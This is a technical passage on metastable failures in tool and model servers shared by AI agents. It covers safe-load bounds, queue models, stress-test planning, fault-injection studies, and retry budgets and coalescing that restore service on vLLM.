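Suppose a search tool can answer 400 calls a second and agents normally send it 160, leaving 240 calls a second of spare capacity. A trigger can start a metastable failure only if the load it adds and the capacity it removes total at least 240 calls a second. If a surge adds 100 calls a second while a fault reduces capacity by 100, the tool receives 260 and can answer 300, so no lasting queue forms.

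This result assumes that retries begin only when the system is overloaded. But a faulty tool may return errors immediately, and agents will retry even though its servers are nearly idle. Such a fault counts as a loss of all the tool's capacity, because the tool completes no useful work while the fault lasts.

The limit of the stable state, which earlier sections calculated from retries alone, also depends on how far feedback can reduce capacity:

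safe load = capacity / (w_L × w_C)

Here w_L is the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the load, and w_C is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. If the agents' client library retries each call three times, the tool can receive the same call four times, so w_L is 4. If no feedback lowers the tool's capacity, w_C is 1. The safe load is then a quarter of capacity, or 100 calls a second.

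If clients retry without limit, no load is guaranteed to be safe. Where several layers retry, w_L is the product of their attempts.

The agents' 160 calls a second exceed the safe load of 100, so a metastable failure is possible, though it may not be likely. The bound assumes that every attempt at every call fails, and Huang and colleagues do not claim that real systems come close to it. In one of their experiments, database clients could send each request up to five times, but the load peaked at only about three times its normal level during a lasting failure.

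The bound becomes very conservative when capacity can also fall. By the rough calculation in the section on slow sessions, losing the cache cut the capacity of Lu and colleagues' test server from 44 sessions a minute to 3, so w_C is about 15. With three retries per call, the bound would limit load to less than 2% of capacity. Few operators would buy sixty servers to do the work of one, so most will have to run above the bound and learn more about the risk.

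### How long a trigger can last

A system above its safe load can still survive a short trigger. Huang and colleagues show that it recovers if the amplification stays below capacity divided by load. For the search tool, that limit is 400/160, or 2.5.

Suppose a fault cuts the tool's capacity to 60 calls a second, and calls time out after ten seconds. The queue grows by 100 calls a second. After six seconds it holds 600 calls, and a call that joins at that point would wait ten seconds to reach the front, so the first timeouts come 16 seconds after the fault began. If engineers repair the fault before then, no call times out, the amplification factor stays at 1, and the tool recovers.

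Amplification can keep growing after the trigger ends, though. Suppose the repair takes 25 seconds, clients retry immediately, and the tool doesn't discard calls that clients have given up on. When the repair finishes, the tool is receiving twice the original load, below the limit of 2.5. But the retries sent at 16 seconds still have about a thousand older calls ahead of them, and they time out too, one second after the repair. The load rises to three times the original, or 480 calls a second, but the repaired tool can answer only 400. An engineer who uses this bound therefore needs the highest amplification that could follow a trigger of a given length, which is harder to estimate than the amplification when the trigger ends.

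During an incident, engineers can use the same quantities to judge whether removing the trigger would be enough for the system to recover. It is enough only while the shortfall is smaller than the trigger's contribution. In the retry storm from the first section, the interference contributed 400 requests a second, so ending it would have worked when the server was 100 requests a second short but not once it was 800 short. If the trigger is a surge of users, its contribution also includes retries of the extra requests.

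### A queue that can be worked out by hand

Haeberlen and co-authors describe a model, simple enough to run by hand, that shows how a queue changes over time, which these bounds do not. Time advances in rounds, and each unit of work is a token. In their main example, a server handles three requests a round and its queue holds at most ten. If more than four requests are waiting, the excess times out and clients send copies, up to three a round.

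If the queue holds q requests, clients are sending r copies, and a new requests arrive, the next round has

- a queue of a + max(q − 3, 0) + r, up to a limit of 10
- q − 4 copies, but no fewer than 0 and no more than 3.

Suppose a burst leaves either nine or ten requests in the queue and no new requests ever arrive.

| Round | Queue, starting from 9 | Copies | Queue, starting from 10 | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
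| 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 |

The queue of nine clears in six rounds, but the queue of ten settles at seven and stays there forever, because in each round the server handles three requests and clients add three copies.

If clients could send only two copies a round, the queue of ten would clear as well. But if one new request also arrived each round, the two copies would keep the queue at eight. The server would be stuck even though new requests were only a third of the load it can handle. To be sure of clearing the queue, the operator has to keep the total of new requests and copies below three a round.

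Haeberlen and co-authors call a state strongly metastable if no later sequence of requests can return the system to normal. The queue of ten is an example, because even turning away every user would not clear it. A state is weakly metastable if a suitable change in the incoming requests, such as a short pause, can return the system to normal.

The queue of ten persists without new requests only because clients in the model never stop retrying. Real clients usually stop after a few attempts, so a retry storm would end if no new requests arrived. But limiting the number of attempts does not rule out a metastable failure, as Farahbakhsh and colleagues note. While users keep sending requests, each one can start a new series of retries.

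### Why a feedback loop is necessary but not sufficient

Haeberlen and co-authors prove that a system in their model can have a metastable state only if it contains a feedback cycle, meaning that some quantity depends, directly or indirectly, on its own earlier value. Without a cycle, every output depends only on a fixed number of recent inputs. If that number is twenty, two copies of the system that received the same requests for twenty rounds would then behave identically, whatever had happened to them before.

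A system can contain a cycle without being metastable. If clients never retry, the example reduces to an ordinary queue. Its length still depends on its length in the previous round, which is a cycle, but it has no metastable state. Suppose two copies of this system receive the same new requests, but one starts with a long queue and the other starts empty. Whenever the first copy completes more work than the second, the difference between their queues shrinks by the extra amount completed. Because that difference is finite, the two copies eventually behave alike.

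An engineer can therefore set aside any part of a system that has no feedback cycle, but has to examine the rest. For small models, Haeberlen and co-authors give a search procedure that determines whether a suspect state is metastable. It runs two copies of the model side by side, one from the empty state and one from the suspect state, and tries every possible sequence of inputs. The suspect state is metastable if the copies can enter a repeating series of states in which their outputs differ.

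The example has at most 176 states, so there are at most about 31,000 pairs to check. Adding a second system of the same size would square both numbers, so the search soon becomes impractical as systems grow.

The model also shows why surviving large bursts is weak evidence of safety. Haeberlen and co-authors construct a system that runs away only after receiving exactly five tokens in one round and four in the next, so testing it with single bursts of any size would not reveal the problem.

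### From a Markov chain to a stress test

The token model always gives the same result for the same inputs, but in a real service chance can decide whether a queue clears. Isaacs and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, combine several tools that take chance into account. An engineer describes the service once in a short program that lists its queues, workers, timeouts and retries, then analyzes it with increasingly realistic methods.

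| Tool | Typical time | What an engineer learns | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart of likely changes | Milliseconds | Roughly where the system tips over | Hides less likely changes |
| Markov chain | Seconds to minutes | Average queue and recovery time | Treats retries as averages |
| Simulation | Minutes | What happens to each request | Leaves out real machines and networks |
| Emulation | Hours | How real communication software behaves | Replaces the service's work with a pause |
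| Stress test | Hours or more | How the real service behaves | Too slow for trying many settings |

In one example, a server can answer an average of 10 requests a second and receives 5 new ones. Clients time out after five seconds and retry up to five times. Counting the original, each request can arrive six times, so the safe load is 10/6, or about 1.7 new requests a second. The actual load is three times that, so this calculation can't show whether the server would get stuck.

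A Markov chain is a model that moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Here, a state is the number of requests at the server and the number waiting to be retried. In the chart for this example, both numbers tend to grow once there are more than about 40 requests at the server and at least 30 waiting to be retried.

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, a longer paper by Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), gives the equations that explain these figures. With n retries and a timeout of τ seconds, v waiting requests produce nv/[(n + 1)τ] retries a second. For this server that is v/6, so 30 waiting requests produce 5 retries a second. Together with 5 new requests a second, these retries use the server's full capacity.

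The server needs five seconds on average to answer 50 requests, but service times vary, so some requests time out in shorter queues. The formula in the same paper gives a request about a 9% chance of timing out in a queue of 40, a little over 50% in a queue of 50, and more than 90% in a queue of 60.

### Why a shorter queue recovers

Isaacs and colleagues simulated this server with two limits on its queue. They sent 5 requests a second for five minutes, 15 a second for ten minutes, and then 5 a second for 30 minutes. The server recovered when the limit was 35 requests but was still stuck at the end when it was 150.

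A full queue of 150 requests takes 15 seconds to serve, three times the timeout. The server answers every request too late, so its goodput is zero and clients keep retrying. A full queue of 35 takes only 3.5 seconds. The server refuses requests that don't fit in the queue, but it answers the rest in time. It gives 10 useful answers a second, more than enough for the 5 new requests that arrive each second.

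As a rule of thumb, the queue limit should be well below the service rate multiplied by the timeout, which is 50 here. A shorter queue makes the server refuse more requests during a surge, which may make operators hesitate, but the extra requests accepted by a queue of 150 do not get useful answers once it has filled up.

The same comparison applies to a model server. In Zhang and Wang's experiments, the burst left about 182 seconds of work in the queue, but clients waited only 120 seconds, so a call that arrived at the end of the burst could not succeed on its first attempt.

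When Isaacs and colleagues repeated the longer-queue test in the emulator, the server got stuck again. Retries made up a 20% larger share of requests than in the simulation, and the researchers had not yet found out why. They report that operators give little weight to any of these results until a test on the real service confirms them. Markov chain calculations and simulations are mainly useful for choosing what to test. A few dozen simulations can check the findings of thousands of Markov chain calculations, and an engineer can then test one promising case in the emulator and on the real service.

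### How long "stuck" lasts

Alvaro and colleagues define metastability by comparing two time scales. A server with retries may tend to settle into one of two states, with its queue either empty or full. It is metastable if it quickly reaches one of these states from any other state but very rarely moves between them.

More exactly, the definition compares two kinds of escape probability. For each of the two states, the first kind is the chance that a server leaving that state reaches the other before coming back. For every other state, the second kind is the chance that a server starting there reaches one of the two before returning. The server is metastable if the largest probability of the first kind, multiplied by the number of states, is tiny compared with the smallest of the second kind.

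They prove that this property appears in the chain's eigenvalues, which are numbers that can be calculated from its transition rates. One eigenvalue is always zero. If there are two metastable states, a second eigenvalue is very close to zero, and its size is roughly one divided by the average time the server takes to leave the less stable state for the other. For example, if that eigenvalue were 0.0001 per second, the server would take about 10,000 seconds on average to switch, or nearly three hours.

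The paper also proves that a full queue in this model always drains eventually, even during a retry storm. "Stuck" therefore means stuck for a very long time here, whereas in the token model it can mean stuck forever. An operator would hardly notice the difference if the queue takes months to drain.

Random fluctuations in arrivals can also push a healthy server into the bad state. Huang and Liu saw this happen in 2 of 12 runs without a burst, 25 and 30 minutes after the start. Their estimate of how long a healthy server would last before this happened was too short by a factor of about ten.

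The safe load can be far below the load at which a system can get stuck. In the main example from Alvaro and colleagues, a server answers 10 requests a second, and clients time out after nine seconds and retry up to three times. The safe load is 2.5 requests a second, but in the Markov chain the server is metastable only when about 9 to 10.5 requests arrive each second. In simulation, a server receiving 9.5 requests a second was still stuck ten minutes after a surge, while one receiving 8 recovered quickly.

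This is partly because the queue limit was 100. A full queue takes ten seconds to serve, only one second longer than the timeout, so a small cut in load is enough to bring waiting times back below the timeout. The chain also allows at most 20 requests to wait for a retry, which limits retries to about 1.7 a second. This example therefore doesn't show that servers with three retries are generally safe at 80% of capacity.

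The chain also needs calibration. Alvaro and colleagues adjusted it until it matched the average of 200 simulated runs, which raised the timeout in the model from 9 seconds to 10.54. Without this adjustment, the chain's queue lengths differed clearly from those in the simulation.

The last example is closer to an agent framework that waits for a tool. One server receives a request every two seconds and passes it to a second server, which can handle 2.8 a second. The first server allows five retries and the second allows three, so a request can produce up to 24 attempts. The calculation showed that the system could take ten million seconds, almost four months, to settle into its long-run behaviour. Such a long settling time is a sign of metastability, although the system looked stable at first glance on the chart.

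### When an agent changes its request

In all these models, a retry is a copy of the original request, sent to the same service. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), agents switched to another tool after 57% of failed calls, fell back on some other way of finishing after 22%, and retried after only 21%. The faults did not significantly change the total number of tool calls.

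Replanning may therefore put less load on a failing tool than the models assume, and more on the tools that replace it. Suppose two search tools can each answer 100 calls a second, and each receives 60. If the first fails and 57% of its callers switch to the second, the second receives about 94. It can still answer them all, but a few retries would overload it. Calculating the safe load for each tool separately would miss this risk, so the calculation should include the calls that arrive when any other tool fails.

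Requests that look new may also be retries in effect. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports that agents returned to the same tool at least three times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials, but rarely sent exactly the same call. Counting only identical requests would therefore underestimate w_L.

### When each call needs more work

The safe-load formula can allow for growing conversations if an engineer measures how much capacity the server loses without its cache. Huang and Liu measured this for a model server. With the cache turned off, each prompt token took about 0.146 milliseconds to process. Each test session made 25 calls as its conversation grew from 6,000 to 37,000 tokens. A whole session therefore contained about 540,000 prompt tokens and took 78 seconds of server time.

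A stuck server can therefore complete about 46 sessions an hour, and its backlog can shrink only if fewer than that arrive. With a working cache, the same server could complete about 180 an hour. Losing the cache cuts capacity to about a quarter, which reduces the safe load as much as allowing three retries per call. If clients also retried three times, the safe load would be about a sixteenth of the capacity with a working cache.

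To test the calculation, Huang and Liu let the server collapse, then reduced arrivals. At 22 sessions an hour the remaining work shrank, at 36 it stayed roughly level, and at 50 it grew, so the estimate of 46 was about right. They stress that the condition is necessary for recovery but does not predict which bursts will cause a collapse. At 126 sessions an hour, bursts of 11 and 13 extra sessions caused lasting failures, while a burst of 17 did not. The outcome also depended on how far along the other sessions were when the burst arrived.

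### When many agents make the same choice

The Markov chain assumes that requests arrive independently, but agents built from the same model may react to the same information in the same way. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) points out that overload occurs at a predictable rate when agents choose independently at random, but that the total load varies much more when they reason similarly about a shared history.

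Suppose 1,000 agents each choose between two tools with equal probability. If they choose independently, the number that pick the first tool has a standard deviation of about 16, so a tool with room for 600 will almost never be overloaded. If the correlation between any two agents' choices is only 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 159, and the tool will often be overloaded.

Some experiments have found much stronger agreement. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports one test in which agents that saw the same record of an earlier success all chose the same option, in all 24 runs. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared daily warning led agents to crowd onto one road even though switching would have been better.

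Neither experiment involved a failing service, but an error message or outage notice that reaches every agent could have a similar effect. The bounds can easily include this possibility by treating a move of the whole population as the trigger. In the example with two tools, all 500 agents using the first might switch to the second at once. The second tool would then need room for 1,000 agents, not 600, to be sure of avoiding an overload.

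## Testing with a deliberate disturbance

Calculations can show that a system might get stuck, but they leave out much of what decides whether a particular disturbance will do it. An engineer can find out by causing the disturbance on purpose, ending it, and watching whether goodput returns. The test has five steps:

1. Measure how much load the system can handle.
2. Run it at a chosen base load until it settles.
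3. Apply a trigger, either a load surge or a cut in capacity.
4. Remove the trigger completely.
5. Keep the base load running and watch goodput.

The last step is easy to leave out. If all load stops when the surge ends, the queue will almost certainly clear, because clients run out of retries and no new requests replace them.

To measure capacity, Zhang and Wang turned off retries and multiplied the arrival rate by 1.5 every five minutes until calls began to pile up. In the last five minutes, 3.39 calls arrived each second and the queue grew by 0.61 calls a second, so the server was handling 2.78. The base load should match a load that occurs in normal operation, such as the daily peak.

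Testing a live service can damage it. Huang and colleagues describe a peak-load test at Twitter, on a service that had been running for several years. Load peaked 48 minutes into the test, and requests began to fail. Engineers shed load at 83 minutes and again at 106, but the success rate kept falling even after load returned to its earlier level. The service met its target again only after engineers restarted it. A separate copy is safer to test, although a copy with a single server cannot show overload spreading from one server to another.

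### Varying both size and duration

Huang and colleagues also ran controlled tests on MongoDB, a widely used database, with three copies of the data on separate machines. Clients inserted about 6,200 records a second, gave up on a request after three seconds, and retried it up to four times. One minute into each run, the researchers restricted the main machine's processor for nine or ten seconds. They kept the clients running until 500 seconds had passed.

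| Cut in processor capacity | Duration | Requests a second before the cut | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Stuck |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that got stuck, attempts rose to about 20,000 a second, while successful requests fell by about 90%, to 600. An engineer who had tested only the 78% cut, or only a nine-second cut, would have concluded that the database could handle the disturbance.

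The differences are larger than they look. A 78% cut leaves 22% of the processor and an 80% cut leaves 20%, so the database had about a tenth less processor capacity. In the run that got stuck, failures and retries also increased during the last second of the cut. Huang and colleagues report one run of each setting, so chance may have affected where the boundary appeared. The last row doesn't show that 4,200 requests a second is a safe load, because a longer cut might have left the database stuck at that load too.

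Two surges that leave the same backlog can have different effects if they differ in size and duration. Suppose clients time out after 30 seconds. A surge at twice the server's capacity for 60 seconds leaves 60 seconds of unfinished work, and so does one at 1.5 times capacity for 120 seconds. The first clients time out just as the shorter surge ends, but in the longer surge they time out 30 seconds before the end, so their retries add to it.

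A good first trigger leaves about as much work as clients will wait for. With a timeout of 120 seconds, all three models that Zhang and Wang tested recovered from a surge that left 54 seconds of work, two recovered from one that left 107 seconds, and none recovered in time from one that left 182 seconds.

### Mapping the vulnerable region

An engineer can repeat the test at several loads to map which triggers the system survives at each one. Huang and colleagues made such maps for two other sustaining effects.

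The researchers first reproduced the Twitter failure in a small Java program. Java periodically pauses a program to clear unused data from memory. When many requests are waiting, Java has more data to examine, so the pauses take longer and the queue grows. The researchers stopped the program for up to about a minute while requests kept arriving, then let it continue. At high loads, even a short stop left it stuck in this cycle, while at low loads it mostly recovered unless the stop was very long. Raising the memory limit from 256 to 384 megabytes let the program survive longer stops and higher loads, but it could still get stuck.

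The other experiment used a website with a database of 34.6 million entries and a one-gigabyte cache. The researchers deleted the most popular items from the cache and watched the site for an hour. At low loads, the site recovered even when they emptied the whole cache. At higher loads, deleting only part of the cache kept the database overloaded and prevented the cache from refilling. The site could recover from a larger loss when the timeout was two seconds instead of one.

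At the same load, a website with a usual hit rate of 95% recovered from larger losses than one with 80%, because a few very popular items accounted for most of its requests. But the higher hit rate also let the operator accept more traffic, so the site was vulnerable over a much wider range of loads.

The choice of trigger affects such a map. Deleting popular items from a cache is a mild test because they return most quickly. Lowering the hit rate by the same amount in another way might have left the site stuck at lower loads.

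### How long to hold the base load

A test has to distinguish a stuck system from one that is slowly working through a backlog. During a 60-second surge at twice capacity, the system completes half of what arrives, which leaves a backlog of 60 seconds of work. If the base load is 70% of capacity, the remaining 30% can go toward the backlog, so clearing it takes 60/0.3, or 200 seconds, even without a feedback loop. If the test ended two minutes after the surge, a system that was recovering normally would look stuck.

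In general, if a surge of s times capacity lasts for a time d, and the base load is a share b of capacity, then

time to clear the backlog = (s − 1)d / (1 − b).

At a base load of 90%, the same surge takes 600 seconds to clear. If the trigger instead cuts capacity to a share c of normal, with c below b, the backlog takes (b − c)d/(1 − b) to clear. For example, cutting capacity to 40% for a minute at a base load of 70% leaves a backlog that would take 18 seconds to process at full capacity. It takes a minute to clear because new work keeps arriving.

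Zhang and Wang raised the load from 60% of capacity to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds. By this formula, the backlog takes about 455 seconds to clear. With retries turned off, service met their definition of recovery after 480 to 540 seconds. A tester using a five-minute hold would therefore have classed a server with no retry loop as stuck.

The hold should also outlast the retries of requests that arrived during the surge. Zhang and Wang's clients made up to four attempts of 120 seconds each and waited at most three seconds between attempts after a timeout. They had therefore stopped retrying calls from the surge within about 490 seconds of its end. The hold lasted 720 seconds, so any retries near the end of the hold came from calls that had arrived at the base load.

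Some systems drain too slowly to finish within any convenient hold. In one comparison, Huang and Liu turned off the prefix cache, lowered the load to about 80% of what the server could then handle, and sent a burst of 16 extra sessions. Each session needs about 78 seconds of server time without the cache, so the burst added about 21 minutes of work. Clearing that with only a fifth of capacity free should take well over an hour and a half. The runs ended 70 minutes after the burst, when two of the four were still draining. Their shrinking backlogs distinguished them from the stuck servers with caches, whose backlogs kept growing.

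A comparison like this can also show that the hold is too short. This is the case if the system can't recover from the same disturbance in the available time even with the suspected loop turned off.

### Making the test load behave like agents

The load for a test can come from recorded agent sessions or from live models. In a replay, a program sends calls of the recorded lengths in the recorded order, so every run contains the same work. But a recorded agent cannot switch to another tool when one fails, so a replay misses any loop that depends on replanning. Shortening the recordings can also understate cache use, because the longest conversations take up the most cache. Huang and Liu cut off sessions at 38,000 tokens, which shortened 26% of them.

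Live models do react to failures, but they cost more and behave differently from run to run, so an engineer needs more runs to see the effect of the disturbance. As a compromise, the engineer could let a few live agents use a failing tool, count the extra calls they make to each service, and add those calls to the replay.

A replayed session should wait between model calls for as long as the original tool took. Lu and colleagues kept these delays, which had a median of 0.42 seconds in one set of sessions and 0.05 seconds in another. A test that leaves them out can make a server look safer than it is, because a session waiting for a tool still needs its place in the cache. Using the median for every call would remove the occasional long delays, when keeping that place matters most. Even recorded delays don't account for the possibility that the tools themselves become slower when more agents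 use them.

New sessions should arrive whether or not earlier ones have finished. Many test programs instead simulate a fixed group of closed-loop users, who each wait for a response before sending another request. Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter (2006), in *Open Versus Closed*, found that most of the web testing tools they surveyed worked this way. At the same load, average response times could be at least ten times longer when requests arrived independently of earlier responses, and a clear difference remained even with 1,000 simulated users.

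They also studied partly open load, the kind that agent sessions produce. When each user makes many requests, it behaves much like load from a fixed group. But a fixed group cannot grow, so testing agents with one can miss failures that appear only as more sessions open. The hit rate on Lu and colleagues' server collapsed only when the open conversations together reached about twice the size of the cache. A test limited to the 42 sessions open at the start of their runs would probably have missed the failure.

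Zhang and Wang sent independent calls with no sessions. This suits a test of retries, but it leaves out the growing conversations that fill a cache. New calls also keep arriving at a rate that real agents could not maintain while waiting for answers.

### Pairs and repeats

Huang and Liu's main test used twelve pairs of runs. In each pair, the same base sessions arrived at the same times in both runs, but one run also received a burst. Only the run with the burst got stuck in nine pairs, both runs got stuck in two, and neither did in one. If the burst made no difference, either run would be equally likely to be the stuck one in each of the nine pairs where only one got stuck. The chance that it would be the run with the burst in all nine, or the run without it in all nine, would be 2/2⁹, or about 0.4%.

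The runs without a burst also show whether the base load is too high. In one series with the larger model Qwen3-32B, all four runs with a burst collapsed, but so did all four without one, after 25 to 35 minutes. If the runs without a burst had been stopped after 20 minutes, the burst would have seemed responsible, so a comparison run should last as long as the run with the burst. Small differences in timing can grow even between paired runs, so a single pair with different outcomes is weak evidence that the burst caused the difference.

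Each pair should use a new random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of arrivals. In another test, Huang and Liu emptied the cache and interrupted the requests in progress, much as a restart would, and one run in five got stuck. At that rate, a single run would not reveal the problem 80% of the time.

Even several successful runs leave considerable doubt. If none of n independent runs gets stuck, the true chance of getting stuck could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. That limit is 45% after five runs, 26% after ten and about 10% after thirty.

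### Deciding in advance what counts as recovery

Service is often uneven after a surge, so an engineer who defines recovery only after the test can usually find a few minutes of data to support either conclusion, that the system recovered or that it didn't. The November 2026 studies used three different definitions of recovery.

| Study | Rule | What the rule can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wang | Recovered once at least 98% of calls succeed within 120 seconds in each of two consecutive minutes, with almost nothing waiting | Calls lost earlier, or a later relapse |
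| Huang and Liu | Stuck if the hit rate falls below 0.5 and stays there in every five-minute period until the end | A retry storm while the cache still works |
| Lu and colleagues | Stuck if the last two 20-minute periods are slow, improve by less than 25%, and have a hit rate at least 0.10 below normal | The same |

Lu and colleagues use separate labels for a server that stays slow while its cache works ("overloaded") and one that is still improving ("recovering"). Raising the hit-rate threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 changed none of their labels.

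For a system that may contain several loops, goodput is the better measure of whether service has returned. If it has not, the hit rate and the number of retries can help explain why. Under any recovery rule, a failed run shows only that the system did not recover within the hold.

### Fault-injection tests on agents

Fault injection means deliberately causing errors or delays to see how a system responds. The practice became known as chaos engineering after Netflix used it on its own services. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies it to agents that use tools. Such tests mostly measure whether agents complete their tasks, so they provide little evidence about whether a service the agents share would recover.

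*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* describes one of the larger tests, with 1,350 runs. The test used faults based on problems reported in public MCP tool servers. These faults reduced the average task score from 8.1 to 3.2 out of 10. About 91% of them were permanent, and fewer than 1% affected just one call. A permanent fault never ends, so it can't be used to test whether a system recovers afterwards. Each run also covered a single task, so there weren't many agents calling a tool at once and overloading it.

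*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects faults at every tool step with the same probability, set between 0 and 50%. At 10%, a ten-step task has a 65% chance of at least one fault. The rate stays constant throughout a task, so this test has no recovery phase either. The paper compares recovery methods using the same seeds for each, but the fault schedule also depends on the method, so two methods may not face exactly the same faults. A paired test should choose the disturbance independently of the system being tested.

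*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) compares matched runs of agent groups with and without faults in the messages between agents. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a program that can delay model and tool calls or return rate-limit errors for model calls. The program marks each fault in the record of the run. An engineer could adapt it to return rate-limit errors to every agent for five minutes and then stop.

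In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested what happens when a crash or a repeated delivery interrupts an agent's action. Xu fixed the analysis plan before the trials, collected 96 model responses and replayed them under ten kinds of fault. A database at the receiving end counted the actions independently of the agent's records. In 200 comparisons, three simpler designs each repeated the action 117 times, while the full design, which recorded actions and checked them after a crash, never did.

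When Xu turned off the check but kept the other protections, the agent software still did not repeat any actions. But in all 100 comparisons where the crash came after the action, the software could not tell whether the action had happened. A test that counted only repeated actions would have missed this problem. Overload tests that count only retries have a similar weakness, because an agent that gives up sends no retries but still leaves its task unfinished.

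### A worked test plan

Suppose a company's coding agents share a model server that can complete 10 sessions a minute when its cache is working. At the daily peak, 6 new sessions arrive each minute. A session normally takes 10 minutes. If one has not finished after 30 minutes, a supervising program cancels it and restarts it, at most once. The company tests a copy of the server with recorded sessions, including their tool delays.

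| Minutes | New sessions a minute | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 6 | Let the number of open sessions settle at about 60 |
| 30 to 40 | 20 | Surge |
| 40 to 140 | 6 | Hold |

The surge brings in 10 more sessions a minute than the server can complete, which leaves a backlog of 100. After the surge, the server has spare capacity for 4 sessions a minute, so the backlog should clear in 25 minutes. A session from the end of the surge can last an hour if the program restarts it, so the last sessions end by minute 100. The hold continues for 40 minutes after that.

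The company counts a session as useful if it finishes within 20 minutes of arriving. It compares sessions that arrive in minutes 100 to 110 and 110 to 120 with the same sessions in a paired run without a surge. Service has recovered if, in each group, at least 95% as many sessions finish in time as in the paired run. The test ends when the last of these sessions reaches its 20-minute limit.

Ten pairs take about 47 hours on one server. If any surge run gets stuck while its partner stays healthy, the company can try two smaller surges, one of 15 sessions a minute for ten minutes and one of 20 a minute for five. Both leave a backlog of 50, so comparing them separates the effect of duration from that of size. The company can reuse the ten runs without a surge as partners.

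| Run with the surge | Run without it | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers | Healthy | The server survived this surge on this sequence of arrivals |
| Stuck, backlog steady or growing | Healthy | Probably a metastable failure |
| Slow, backlog shrinking | Healthy | The hold was too short |
| Stuck | Stuck | The base load may be too high |

The company could also test a shared search tool by making every search return an error for ten minutes, in place of the surge. That test needs live agents, because the recorded ones would carry on as if the search had worked.

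## Limiting retries so that service returns

If a test leaves a server stuck, the engineer has to limit the retries that keep it stuck. In Zhang and Wang's tests on overloaded model servers, the obvious first step of cancelling work for disconnected clients never restored service by itself while clients kept retrying. Their 137 runs also covered several common ways of limiting retries.

### Why cancelling abandoned work was not enough

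Zhang and Wang served three open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with vLLM on one GPU. Each call had a prompt of about 12,000 tokens and an answer of about 400. As in the previous section, the load was 0.6 times the server's capacity, with a 107-second surge to 2.7 times capacity. Calls kept arriving for twelve minutes after the surge. Clients gave up on an attempt after 120 seconds and, with retries on, resent the call up to three times.

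The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave these results:

| Retries | Cancellation | Calls answered, of those sent after the surge | Service returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 72–75% | After 8 to 9 minutes |
| Off | On | 89–91% | After 6 minutes |
| On | Off | None | No |
| On | On | 13–15% | No |

The other two models recovered in the same settings and failed to recover in the others. With retries and cancellation both on, they answered 28% to 38% of the calls sent after the surge.

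With retries on and cancellation off, no call got an answer, because four attempts per call raise a load of 0.6 times capacity to 2.4 times capacity (calculated in the first section). vLLM accepted work at 2.33 to 2.47 times capacity and completed it at 95% to 98% of capacity, but for clients that had already stopped waiting. Even a limit of one retry would have been too high by the same calculation, since two attempts per call give a load of 1.2 times capacity.

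Cancelling a call allows the server to drop work that nobody is waiting for. With retries on, vLLM completed calls at less than 1% of its capacity, even though every cancellation that Zhang and Wang traced reached it within half a second of the client leaving.

The order of the queue probably explains this. Attempts arrive at about 6.7 a second and leave after at most 120 seconds, so about 800 are waiting at any time. vLLM takes the oldest first, which is also the one closest to its deadline, so the server keeps starting work for clients that are about to time out. A client that times out sends a new attempt, which joins the back of the queue and waits almost two minutes.

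In the traces, the retries that vLLM did begin processing typically had less than half a second left to finish, but a complete answer took about 4.5 seconds even on a lightly loaded server.

Between 79% and 85% of the prompt tokens that vLLM computed were for calls it later cancelled. Between a quarter and a half of that computation was already running on the GPU when the cancellation arrived, so vLLM could not stop it. Processing prompts in smaller pieces reduced this waste and raised the share of calls answered from about 15% to 23%, but service did not return.

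An operator who relies on vLLM's prompt-token counter could easily overlook the waste. The counter includes a prompt's tokens only once the first token of the answer appears, so it omits prompts whose clients left before then. Over a whole run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it missed between a third and a half of the prompt tokens that vLLM computed. In the last four minutes, with vLLM's default step size, it missed 86% to 94%. A program that adds servers when this counter rises would probably have added few or none.

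A second counter, `vllm:prefix_cache_queries_total`, adds each prompt when vLLM admits it for processing. If it rises much faster than `vllm:prompt_tokens_total`, the server is probably starting many prompts that it never answers. After the surge, the gap between the two was 21% to 68% across the three models.

### Refusing retries or attaching them

Zhang and Wang placed a proxy, a program that relays requests, between the clients and vLLM to keep retries from creating new work. One method was a retry budget, which caps retries as a share of first attempts. The proxy refused retries that exceeded 10% of the first attempts in the past minute. When first attempts arrive at 0.6 times capacity, this budget limits the total load, including retries, to 0.66 times capacity, which leaves room to clear the backlog. By the safe-load formula from the section on calculation, the safe load is about 91%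 of capacity with this budget, compared with 25% with three retries per call and no budget.

The other method was coalescing, which attaches a retry to the work already running for the same call. The client receives the answer from the beginning, and the server does the work only once. In effect, the client can wait for up to four attempts of 120 seconds, or eight minutes, without adding load. The surge had left about three minutes of work in the queue, so every answer arrived in time. This method would presumably fail too if the backlog exceeded eight minutes.

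The next table compares the controls that restored service on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. An answer is on time if it arrives within 120 seconds, and late if it arrives after that but within 14 minutes.

| Control | Answered, of calls sent during the surge | Answered, of calls sent from two minutes after it |
|---|---|---|
| None, for comparison | 51–53% | None |
| Retry budget | 51–54% | 78–82% on time, 82–85% in all |
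| Retry budget with cancellation | 51–53% | 99% on time |
| Coalescing | All, nearly half of them late | 83–90% on time, the rest late |
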